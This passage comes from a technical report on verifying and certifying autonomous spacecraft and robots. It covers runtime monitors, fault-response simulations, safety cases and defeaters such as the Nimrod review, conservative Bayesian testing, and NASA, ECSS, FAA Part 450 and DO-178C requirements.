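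Simulations of similar emergencies, with 1,000 trials per method, show how reliable this is. The simulated craft started 10 metres from an obstacle, closing at 1 m/s, with 40 possible faults to consider. The table gives the share of trials in which it stayed safe to the end:

| Method | Both braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters 80% weaker, forward thrusters stuck on at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 futures per step | 77.8% | 84.9% |
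| s-FEAST, 80 futures per step | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Barrier function | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Conventional path planning | 35.4% | 0.1% |

The barrier function did badly because it relied on the most likely fault being the true one. A barrier function can guarantee safety if its model is right, but this one used the wrong model until it was too late. s-FEAST did much better, though it still failed in roughly a third of these deliberately difficult cases when run with about as much computing power as the real robot had.

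The program also can't diagnose a fault missing from its list, and it needs enough time to make test manoeuvres. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes it as an emergency response that briefly takes over the computer and then returns control. A spacecraft could also run it before a risky manoeuvre. The team has also tried it on a tracked ground vehicle.

### Constraints that conflict

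Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the docking craft must brake at 0.005 m/s² or more to avoid its target, but another craft is following so closely that braking harder than 0.002 m/s² would cause a collision from behind. The filter's calculation then has no solution. Unless engineers have planned for this, the software may return an error or repeat an old command.

The usual remedy is to divide constraints into hard ones, which the craft must never violate, and soft ones, which it may violate at a cost. For a soft constraint, the filter can solve

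minimise |u − u_desired|² + ws², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ −s

where s is the size of the violation and w is a large penalty. On the CubeSat, avoiding the Sun took priority over pointing at the assigned direction. The STARS team's prototype control screen lets operators rank constraints, change their limits or switch them off, which is flexible but also allows an operator to disable the one that matters.

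Ranking the constraints can't help when both prevent collisions. Engineers then have to keep the craft out of situations where the two conflict, for example by treating the space between two vehicles as unsafe unless there is room to stop in both directions. Checking each constraint separately would not reveal the conflict, because each can be satisfied on its own.

### When stopping is not safe

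During a landing, or an orbit insertion like BepiColombo's, entering safe mode can mean losing the spacecraft, so the backup has to be able to finish the manoeuvre. This makes the backup more complicated and harder to verify.

Near another spacecraft, orbital mechanics offers a better fallback, which is to coast on a safe path. STARS researchers designed RTA that steers an inspecting satellite into an ellipse around its target, where it can wait without using fuel. It also requires the satellite's path to remain free of collisions for a long period if its thrusters stop working.

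Ground robots can usually brake, but they must still check that the braking path is clear. *Planning to Stop* (2026) treats a certified emergency brake as a safe way to abandon a movement and requires separate evidence that the robot will reach its goal. The distinction matters for any backup, since a robot that stops safely in a doorway may still block everyone else.

### False alarms

Monitors run so often that even a tiny false-alarm rate per check can produce frequent false alarms. At ten checks a second, a monitor makes 864,000 checks a day. If each check has a one in a million chance of a false alarm, there will be about six false alarms a week. On Lunar Trailblazer, a false voltage alarm set off the responses that led to the loss of the mission.

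To avoid reacting to a glitch, engineers can require several bad readings in a row before the monitor acts. Requiring three at ten checks a second delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a craft closing at 1 m/s travels 20 centimetres. But if one glitch corrupts all three readings, the monitor still reacts to it. Auto GCAS limits nuisance alarms by waiting until almost the last moment to act, and a filter makes them less disruptive by making small corrections instead of stopping the mission.

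A monitor can also intervene correctly but then continue the intervention for too long. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in AMPLE-GNC, a simulated spacecraft control system. Its main controller, which adapts to faults during flight, recovered from 97.8% of faults that made an actuator push the wrong way, while a conventional controller without information about the fault recovered from none. A shield enforces nine safety rules written in temporal logic, and the model checker Kind 2 has verified that the shield's predictions are sound.

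The first version of the shield latched, meaning it stayed in control once it had put the spacecraft into a safe hold. An adaptive controller needs a little time to identify a fault, and meanwhile the spacecraft can look out of control. The shield therefore cut off a controller that could have recovered. The verification was not at fault, since sound predictions don't guarantee that intervening is the best response.

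Shojaei's solution gives the controller a deadline, set using a statistical method called split conformal prediction. In the method's basic form, engineers record how long successful recoveries take in, say, 99 simulated cases and set the deadline at the 95th shortest time. A new recovery of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of meeting the deadline. If the spacecraft hasn't recovered by then, the shield takes over. With this change, the controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

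The deadline is reliable only if real faults resemble the simulated ones. A retrained version of the controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases when faults fell outside the range used in training, so the shield would have to act much more often.

### Faults that the monitor shares

DART's collision-avoidance function failed because it used the same wrong navigation data as the rest of the software. The one-in-a-million accident rate calculated above assumed that the controller and its monitor fail independently. If a tenth of the controller's errors come from a bad reading that also causes the monitor to fail, the accident rate is at least a tenth of the controller's error rate of 0.001, or one in 10,000.

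A second copy of the same monitor would make the same mistake, so the monitor needs a different sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, as well as its own processor and power supply. A separate team should also derive its formulas, because duplicating hardware would not remove a shared sign error. For spacecraft that carry crews, NASA (2021) leaves the choice between similar and dissimilar backups to the design and safety analysis. ASTM F3269, a standard for RTA on aircraft, gives engineers a common architecture to start from.

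A system with several monitors needs a rule for how many must raise an alarm before the backup takes over. Suppose each monitor misses one danger in 1,000. With two monitors, if either can trigger the backup, the system misses only one danger in a million, but false alarms nearly double. If both must raise an alarm, false alarms become very rare, but the system misses about two dangers in 1,000. With three monitors and a majority vote, the system misses about three dangers in a million and false alarms are also rare. These figures hold only if the monitors fail independently.

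## Safety cases and the weight of evidence

A simulation estimate, a proof and a monitor each support a different claim about a machine. Whoever approves the machine has to judge what they show together, and a safety case is the argument that connects them. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

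### A safety case for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm moves replacement modules around the outside of a space station. A neural network steers it, and a simple monitor applies the brakes if the arm gets too close to the station. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm hits the station in fewer than 1 in 10,000 moves |
| Context | Modules of up to 200 kg, speeds of up to 20 cm/s, mapped parts of the station only |
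| Argument | A collision requires the controller to steer towards the station and the monitor to miss it |
| Evidence | The controller steers towards the station in at most 1 in 100 moves; the monitor misses at most 1 in 500 dangerous approaches |
| Defeaters | Stated reasons to doubt any of the above |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a ground trial in which the arm hit a mock-up. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a simulator that treats a flexible arm as rigid. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the failure rates for the controller and the monitor can both be right, but the claim can still be wrong if the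 two tend to fail together.

A safety case needs to divide large claims into smaller ones. For JPL's onboard planner MEXEC, Smith and colleagues divided the claim that the planner runs safely into one claim that it doesn't corrupt the spacecraft's software or data and another that its interactions with operators and flight software are safe. Ordinary software checks already dealt with corruption, so the team concentrated on the interactions. The interactions are safe if the team has found every plausible hazard and the planner is safe from each of them. Hazard analysis supports the first condition, and efficient test suites support the second.

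### MDA Space's anomaly detector

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case that the robotics company MDA Space is developing with Critical Systems Labs. The safety case covers a neural-network-style detector on the ground that checks data from a space robot for signs of failure. Fixed rules and human operators already check the same data. The guiding principle is that adding the detector should make operations safer.

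The argument has two main branches. One is that the detector's actions are bounded, which fits its role of displaying results while operators decide what to do. The other is that it reduces risk overall, and this claim divides by situation:

- **No anomaly is present.** A false alarm could waste time or prompt an unnecessary action.
- **An anomaly is present and the detector finds it.** Operators get a warning they might otherwise have missed.
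- **An anomaly is present and the detector misses it.** Operators have to find it themselves, as they did before.

The most interesting defeater, in the last case, is that operators may come to trust the detector and stop looking. Suppose operators alone miss 10 anomalies in 100, and the detector misses 20. If the operators stay as alert as before, and their misses are unrelated to the detector's, only 2 in 100 get past both. If they stop checking, 20 get through, twice as many as before the company installed the detector. The case therefore needs evidence about people as well as software. The team reviewed human factors research and included operator training in the argument.

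Early test results support some branches better than others. In 3,970 combinatorial tests, the better models found 96.7% of anomalies on average but correctly recognised only 50% of normal cases. The overall pass rate implies that only about ten of those tests were normal cases, so they provide almost no evidence about false alarms. Another set of tests made small changes to normal data that should not have triggered an alarm. The models failed 30 of the 150 tests that shifted the timing by a second. Dividing the tests into cases makes this weakness easy to see, whereas an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it.

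### Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose engineers have proved that the monitor always stops the robot arm in time if the arm is moving at no more than 10 cm/s, the distance reading is accurate to 2 cm, and the brakes deliver at least 80% of their rated force. They still need other evidence to show how often these conditions hold and what happens when they don't.

| Evidence | What it contributes | Main weakness |
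|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the controller | It steers towards the station in at most 1% of moves | The simulator may be wrong |
| Proof | The monitor never misses when the conditions hold | It covers only the simplified model |
| Hardware tests | The conditions held in all 300 trial stops, so they fail at most 1% of the time | There are few tests, on the ground |
| Simulation with the conditions broken | The monitor then misses at most 20% of dangerous approaches | The simulated faults may be too mild |
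| Operating history | The trial stops used speeds and loads recorded on an earlier arm | The earlier arm had a different controller |
| Monitor logs in service | They show how often the conditions fail in orbit | They begin only after approval |

The monitor's miss rate is then

P(miss) = P(conditions hold) × 0 + P(conditions fail) × 0.2 ≤ 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

The safety case uses this figure of 1 in 500. Multiplying it by the controller's 1 in 100 gives a collision probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per move, a fifth of the limit. He and colleagues recommend this kind of target for complex robots because a proof that covers every situation is infeasible. Engineers would instead prove that the overall failure rate is below a threshold.

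The result relies on three upper bounds, and if each has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be only 85%. The proof's model could also be wrong in some way nobody has noticed. If engineers put the chance of that at 1%, and the monitor would then miss half of all dangerous approaches, its estimated miss rate rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. Most of that estimate comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so more simulations of the same model would do little to reduce it.

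Operating records must also show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log lists only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious. Interventions are also hard to score, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

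### When failure rates can be multiplied

The correct formula for the arm is

P(collision) = P(controller errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the controller has erred)

Engineers can use the monitor's average miss rate for the second factor only if the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's errors, meaning that the monitor is as reliable during those errors as it is at other times.

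The 300 trial stops copied ordinary moves, nearly all of them slow. Suppose the controller errs more often at high speed, so that half its errors happen above 10 cm/s, where the proof doesn't apply. The monitor then misses 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all errors, and the collision probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. That is 50 times the earlier result and ten times the limit, although both separate failure rates were correct.

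*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about self-driving cars. A safety system's chance of success depends on the situations the learned controller creates for it, even when the two have separate sensors and processors.

The simplest remedy for the arm is to cap its speed at 10 cm/s. Otherwise, engineers can test the monitor on the controller's errors. To stay within the safety limit, the monitor must miss no more than 1% of them, and showing this takes about 300 errors without a miss. At one error per 100 moves, that means 30,000 simulated moves. A search could provoke errors faster, but the mix of errors might differ from the mix in service.

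### Conservative Bayesian inference

By the 3/N rule, 30,000 real moves without a collision would support the arm's claim at 95% confidence with no other evidence. But the team already has proofs and simulations, which Bayesian inference can take into account. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the operating record begins, and updates it as results come in. However, nobody can justify a complete distribution for a failure rate this small, and the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

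Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at or below some engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a record with no failures, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the limit in the claim. A system barely worse than p is the hardest kind of bad system to expose by testing. After N clean runs, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is at least

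θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

Suppose the team is 90% confident that the arm meets a goal of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. After 9,340 clean moves, (1 − ε)^N is 0.83 and (1 − p)^N is 0.39, so the confidence is

0.9 × 0.83 / (0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.39) ≈ 95%

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean moves needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9,300 |
| 50% | 37,000 |
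| 10% | 64,000 |
| None stated (3/N rule) | 30,000 |

Zhao and colleagues did this calculation for the road deaths that Kalra and Paddock studied. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, would support the claim that they are at least as safe. With 10% prior confidence, the claim would require 476 million miles. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a target of one failure in 1,000 miles and a strong prior, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough.

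The 95% in the 3/N rule means that a worse system would pass the test at most 5% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the test results. In the arm example, most of that confidence comes from the prior, since the 9,340 moves raise it only from 90% to 95%. If the earlier evidence justified a prior of only 50%, the same moves would raise it to 68%.

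The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the record. Claims only slightly looser than the goal still require a long record. With 90% prior confidence, supporting a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 374,000 clean moves, compared with 136,000 under the 3/N rule.

### Old evidence after an update

At 20 moves a day, the arm would take 15 months to complete 9,340 moves, and its developers would probably want to update the software before then. Suppose they retrain the controller, and it now errs in 1 in 200 moves instead of 1 in 100, but a tenth of the remaining errors happen above 10 cm/s, whereas almost none did before. The monitor now misses 2% of the errors, so the probability that the arm hits the station rises fivefold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, even though the controller makes half as many errors.

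The brake tests are still valid after such an update, and so is the proof, provided that the monitor hasn't changed. The controller simulations need repeating, as does any estimate of how often the monitor catches the controller's errors. The record of clean moves is the hardest to deal with, because it describes the old combination.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a compromise between keeping such a record in full and discarding it. In their example, the same vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that it meets a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per scenario in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the summer failure rate is no higher than 10⁻³ is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter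 scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add progressively less.

Salako and Muhammad leave software updates in this framework to future work, but they cite earlier research that reuses evidence from before a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. The retrained arm shows how hard that assumption can be to justify. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a team limits the risk at first and expands operations as the clean record grows. For example, the arm could start with light modules far from the station's windows.

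A machine that learns in service changes without a formal update, so the evidence for its safety gradually loses relevance. Ono and colleagues conclude in their roadmap for planetary exploration that validation of adaptive spacecraft must become continuous, because earlier results may no longer describe future behaviour. They propose "test-while-you-fly", in which a mission tests some abilities only when it is about to need them. A rover with new driving software could first use it on flat ground, compare predicted wheel slip with measured slip, and move to steeper slopes only if the two agree.

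They compare this to approving a human pilot, who shows acceptable behaviour within set limits without facing every possible situation. The approach suits rovers, which can stop and wait, but not a planetary flyby, where the spacecraft has to behave correctly the first time. Even a rover needs a safe way to fail in each trial, so the evidence for the monitor and the fallback still has to be in place before launch.

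### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Military Aviation Authority lists some of its errors:

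- It credited the area where the fire started with fire detection and suppression equipment, but the area had neither.
- It assumed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews used it throughout the flight.
- It put the chance of a leaking fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, when leaks were happening about once a fortnight. If the figure was for a whole aircraft, that many leaks would take about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night.
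- The contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open.

The organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the fleet had aged and the RAF had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s, so much of that record came from different conditions and did not justify the assumption. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case. Very few knew it existed, though any of them could have corrected the error about the hot pipe.

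### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, the inventor of STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies: people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The Lunar Trailblazer team may have done this when it closed the note about its solar panels. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, consider this criticism credible. They reject another criticism, that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, as a false premise.

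Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because regulators tend to require them where the work is already dangerous. But the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is also weak. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without them, but for one-of-a-kind spacecraft there are too few projects and accidents to do that.

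Some researchers calculate a confidence for each claim and combine these values into one figure for the whole case, which can give a false impression of precision. A report from NASA's Langley Research Center found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The result can depend mostly on a guess. For the robot arm, a guessed 1% doubt accounted for most of the estimated risk. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness as well as probability. Checking the logic of the arm's case would have caught the mistaken multiplication, whereas more precise failure rates would not.

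Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having operators and maintainers help write them in-house instead of paying outside consultants. These changes address the failings of the Nimrod safety case, but a short document written by insiders can still be biased.

### Searching for defeaters

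A more direct way to counter confirmation bias is to make looking for faults part of the job. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and recording each one with the response to it. It also suggests writing a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. According to a summary from the research institute SRI, a team must eventually refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

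*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for these records, with entries for what the doubt concerns, why it matters, who reviewed it, when and where it could arise, and how the team will detect or reduce it. For the Nimrod, a card might have read "the fire suppression system may not cover this bay", and an engineer could have settled this by inspecting the aircraft. For the robot arm, the "when" entry could be "after any retraining of the controller", so that each retraining automatically reopens the question of independence.

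The method depends on somebody thinking of the right doubt, and a team may have the same blind spots when criticising its work as when writing it. Lists of past defeaters can help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) compiles one from published safety cases but leaves testing it with users to future work.

Teams could measure how well their reviews work by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 real ones, they are catching about 80%, and roughly ten real errors remain. The estimate of ten is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the reviewers share the authors' assumptions.

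## Standards and approval for spacecraft and robots

Governments regulate the danger machines pose to people who never agreed to the risk, such as residents of a town under a rocket's flight path. They mostly leave the success of a mission to whoever pays for it. A software fault on a rocket can therefore concern regulators, while the same fault on a Moon lander is a loss only for those who funded it.

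| System | Who approves it | Main text | What the text protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA robotic mission | The NASA directorate that runs it | NASA's risk classes and software standards | The mission, plus people, other spacecraft and other planets |
| European Space Agency mission | The agency, as customer | ECSS standards, through the contract | The mission and people |
| US commercial launch or re-entry | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 14 CFR Part 450 | The public |
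| US commercial spacecraft between launch and re-entry | Its owner and customers, as far as the autonomy is concerned | No general rule | – |
| Robot sold in the European Union | The manufacturer, sometimes with an independent assessor | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Workers and other people nearby |

### NASA's risk classes

NASA (2024) sorts its robotic missions into four classes under directive NPR 8705.4B, which runs until October 2032. Class A has the lowest tolerance for risk and class D the highest. The head of the responsible directorate chooses the class after weighing the mission's priority, length, complexity and cost. A primary mission of more than five years suggests class A and one of less than a year suggests class D, but no single factor decides the class, so a two-month mission could still be class A.

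| Expectation | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerating faults that would end the mission | For all critical items | For the mission's success criteria | At the project's discretion | None |
| Tolerating faults that could injure people or damage other property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software class | B | B | B | C |
| Independent verification and validation | On larger or higher-priority projects | On larger or higher-priority projects | If the directorate selects the project | If the directorate selects the project |

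Independent verification and validation means that a separate NASA organisation, with its own managers and budget, examines the software. A class D mission may not get this review.

NASA's software engineering requirements define the software classes, which have their own lettering. Software class A is for spacecraft that carry people, so even a flagship robotic mission uses software class B. The 2022 edition, NPR 7150.2D, also requires a demanding kind of test coverage, taken from aviation, for any component that a project identifies as safety-critical. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance, which means checking that developers followed the requirements and dealt with the hazards.

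Class D projects must still test their critical functions. For classes B, C and D, the directive calls for end-to-end tests with the flight software wherever possible, and qualified simulators otherwise. Lunar Trailblazer launched without such a test of its solar panels, though the directive had taken effect only a few months earlier.

The classes have no failure probabilities attached. A NASA presentation on risk classification calls the differences between them "more psychological" and cultural than quantitative. For anyone who wants to quantify a class, it suggests the ratio of the project's tolerance for cost and schedule overruns to its tolerance for technical failure. A class A project will accept large overruns to bring technical risk close to zero, while a class D project has little money to spend on reducing risk. A team can therefore use simulation to show only that its lander meets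 a requirement the project set for itself, such as InSight's 99% success rate, and not that the lander is class B.

Some rules apply to every class, including those on range safety, orbital debris, nuclear material and planetary protection, which limits the contamination of other worlds. A project needs formal permission to depart from them. A class D Mars lander may therefore accept a high risk of crashing, but its class does not loosen the limits on contaminating Mars.

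### Europe's space standards

European projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a partnership of space agencies and industry. The standards are not law, but they bind a supplier when a customer such as the European Space Agency writes them into a contract. The customer and supplier can tailor them.

The European standard ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software product assurance. ECSS revised both in 2025. They grade software from A to D by the worst consequence of its failure, whereas a NASA class A reflects how much the agency wants the mission to succeed. For category A software, tests must cover every statement and decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision affects its outcome. Category B requires only the statement and decision coverage. For C and D, customer and supplier agree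 on the coverage.

ECSS also published a machine-learning handbook in November 2024, but its handbooks give non-binding advice. A supplier that wants to fly a neural network still has to agree with its customer, project by project, on what counts as enough evidence.

### The casualty limit for launches

A company that launches a rocket from the United States, or brings a spacecraft back, normally needs an FAA licence under Part 450 of the federal space regulations. Part 450 took effect in March 2021, and four older sets of rules remained in force alongside it until they expired five years later. FAA (2026) reports that all licensing now happens under Part 450 and that the agency had issued 14 such licences by 17 March 2026.

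The central limit concerns expected casualties, E_C. To calculate it, engineers multiply the probability of each kind of accident by the average number of people it would seriously injure or kill, and add up the results:

E_C = Σ P(accident i) × average casualties in accident i

*Safety Requirements*, in the online edition of the federal rules (eCFR), limits the total risk to the general public to 10⁻⁴ per launch, excluding people in aircraft, for whom there is a separate limit. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million. The same two limits apply to re-entries.

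Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of veering off course as it passes a town. If it flies on, it will injure or kill two people on average. If an abort system destroys it straight away, the debris will cause an average of 0.001 casualties. With an abort system that works 999 times in 1,000,

E_C = 0.02 × (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

The launch is within the limit. Without the abort system, E_C would be 0.04, or 400 times the limit. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the one case in 1,000 in which the abort system fails.

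E_C is an average, so it can be the same for a small accident and a much rarer disaster. A one in 10,000 chance of hurting one person and a one in a million chance of hurting 100 people both give an E_C of 10⁻⁴. Part 450 therefore also covers how severe a failure would be if it happened, however unlikely it is. An operator can satisfy this part of the rule by using an abort system, by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, or by convincing the FAA that the vehicle has a good enough record.

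If the operator chooses an abort system, the standard it must meet depends on the same measure. Above 0.01 expected casualties, as in the town example, the system must be "highly reliable". Between 0.001 and 0.01, it must meet a less demanding standard, and Federal Register (2025) calls such a system a reduced-reliability flight safety system.

The limit applies to each flight, so the total yearly risk can grow with traffic. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026), the United States made 217 commercial launches in 2025, and the transportation department expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If every flight carried the maximum allowed risk, the expected number of casualties would rise from about one every 46 years to one a year.

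### Autonomous flight termination

Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched a rocket's track and sent a command to destroy it if it strayed. Many rockets now carry a computer that makes this decision without a human. The computer is a runtime monitor whose backup action is to destroy the rocket, and it is probably the most consequential autonomous system that any space regulator examines in detail.

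Part 450 has no separate chapter for the autonomous version. Its requirements for highly reliable systems apply to the onboard equipment and to any ground equipment. Each portion needs a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If both portions are needed and each just meets that requirement, the whole system works with a probability of about 0.998. Moving the decision on board removes the ground portion, but then more depends on the onboard software.

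By the 3/N rule, showing 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Operators don't run that many destructive tests, and the FAA's rule accepts a combination of design, analysis and testing. As a way to comply, the FAA has accepted tailored versions of two standards from the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges.

The abort rules also address problems that any runtime monitor has. Operators must allow for the delay between crossing a limit and the system's response. If a rocket is travelling at 2 km/s and the response takes half a second, the limit must lie at least a kilometre short of the place it protects. The system must also abort if tracking data become invalid and further flight could cross a limit, or if the rocket is approaching a state that could disable the abort system. Operators must choose limits so that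 an abort does not make things worse, for example by dropping debris on a town the rocket would have passed over.

A reliability figure from hardware tests does not account for a wrong number in the software. The autonomous systems that NASA describes keep the limits for each flight in a file called the mission data load, separate from the common program. If an engineer enters a boundary incorrectly, every copy of the computer will have the same error. Part 450 covers this case because its software rule applies to "any software or data" that could endanger the public, whether by working as intended, by doing something unintended or by doing nothing. The learned weights of a neural network would presumably count as data too.

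For each such item, the operator must assign a level of criticality, write safety requirements and show that the software meets them. Nobody may approve their own work, and a team independent of the developers must test anything safety-critical. The regulation does not set a failure rate for software or require a particular coverage measure. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) describes one acceptable way to comply, but applicants may propose others.

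Crewed rockets add the danger of a false abort. NASA has issued a bulletin of best practices for certifying autonomous termination software on these rockets. The bulletin cites Part 417, one of the launch rules removed from the federal code in March 2026, so teams that follow the bulletin need to check its references against Part 450.

### How Part 450 treats simulation

Operators calculate casualty risk mostly by simulation, and Part 450 sets criteria for whether the FAA should trust the result. The analysis must use accurate data and be statistically valid. Its results must also agree with earlier accidents, tests or more detailed methods, or be more pessimistic. After each flight, the operator must compare what happened with the assumptions in the analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. NASA's InSight team did similar work voluntarily after the spacecraft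 landed, but there was only one InSight, so the lessons could only help later designs.

Part 450 may change soon. In October 2026 the transportation department proposed five revisions to it, one of which would let applicants justify their flight safety methods once for the whole analysis rather than part by part. Three more followed on 5 November. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* explains that one would let operators switch off the abort system during certain phases of flight and switch it on again, and another would clarify when they must abort. The third would let operators account for a spacecraft's break-up when they assess the danger of an uncontrolled re-entry. Comments on these three close on 9 December, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, and the FAA plans a broader overhaul in 2027.

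The proposal to switch off the abort system would need particularly careful testing because it adds two ways to fail that depend on timing. The system could switch off too early or fail to switch back on.

### What no regulator examines

For an orbital flight, Part 450's launch limits end when the vehicle reaches orbit, and its re-entry limits begin with the last health check before the spacecraft leaves orbit. In between, the launch operator must prevent its rocket stages from exploding or hitting people or property in orbit. Other US agencies license a satellite's radio use and its imaging of Earth, and radio licensing includes questions about debris and disposal. But no US agency routinely requires a private company to show that its docking software will brake in time or that its lander will accept a correct altimeter reading.

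If ispace's Hakuto-R had been an American mission, its crash would have broken none of the casualty limits. Investors, insurers and customers bear such losses, and they can demand evidence or raise their prices. That works reasonably well when the owner loses only its own spacecraft, but less well when the spacecraft hits someone else's satellite or leaves debris in a shared orbit, because people who had no say in the testing then bear part of the losses.

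Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, with narrow exceptions. Passengers agree in writing to fly after the company has told them the risks.

### Readiness levels

Without a regulator, the buyer of an autonomous spacecraft needs another way to judge how mature it is. Space agencies have long used technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in flight. The scale works better for a valve than for decision-making software. A valve that has worked in orbit will probably work on the next spacecraft, but a controller that has handled one uneventful orbit may not have faced any of the situations that matter.

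Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" that follows from this. Operators distrust autonomous systems that have had too little testing, so those systems get few chances to be tested. A working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, developed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels to address this problem. These rate a system on separate scales for technical readiness and trust.

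The neural network that steered a CubeSat in 2026 shows why two scales help. Its flight counts for a lot on an ordinary readiness scale, but a single orbit gives much less reason to trust it with an expensive satellite. The levels help a programme manager decide what to test next, but a high score is not a licence and does not give a failure probability.

### Aviation's software rules

Spacecraft engineers have borrowed many of their software methods from civil aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on showing that airliner equipment is safe enough. The customary limits are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁵ for a major one.

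DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't try to show that a program meets those rates, which Butler and Finelli found to be beyond the reach of testing. It sets a level of effort according to the damage that a failure could do:

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a software failure | What tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, decision and condition |
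| B | Hazardous | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | DO-178C does not apply |

The requirement for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. Take a docking program that aborts if the craft is close and fast, or if the crew commands it:

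| Test | Close | Fast | Crew command | Abort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

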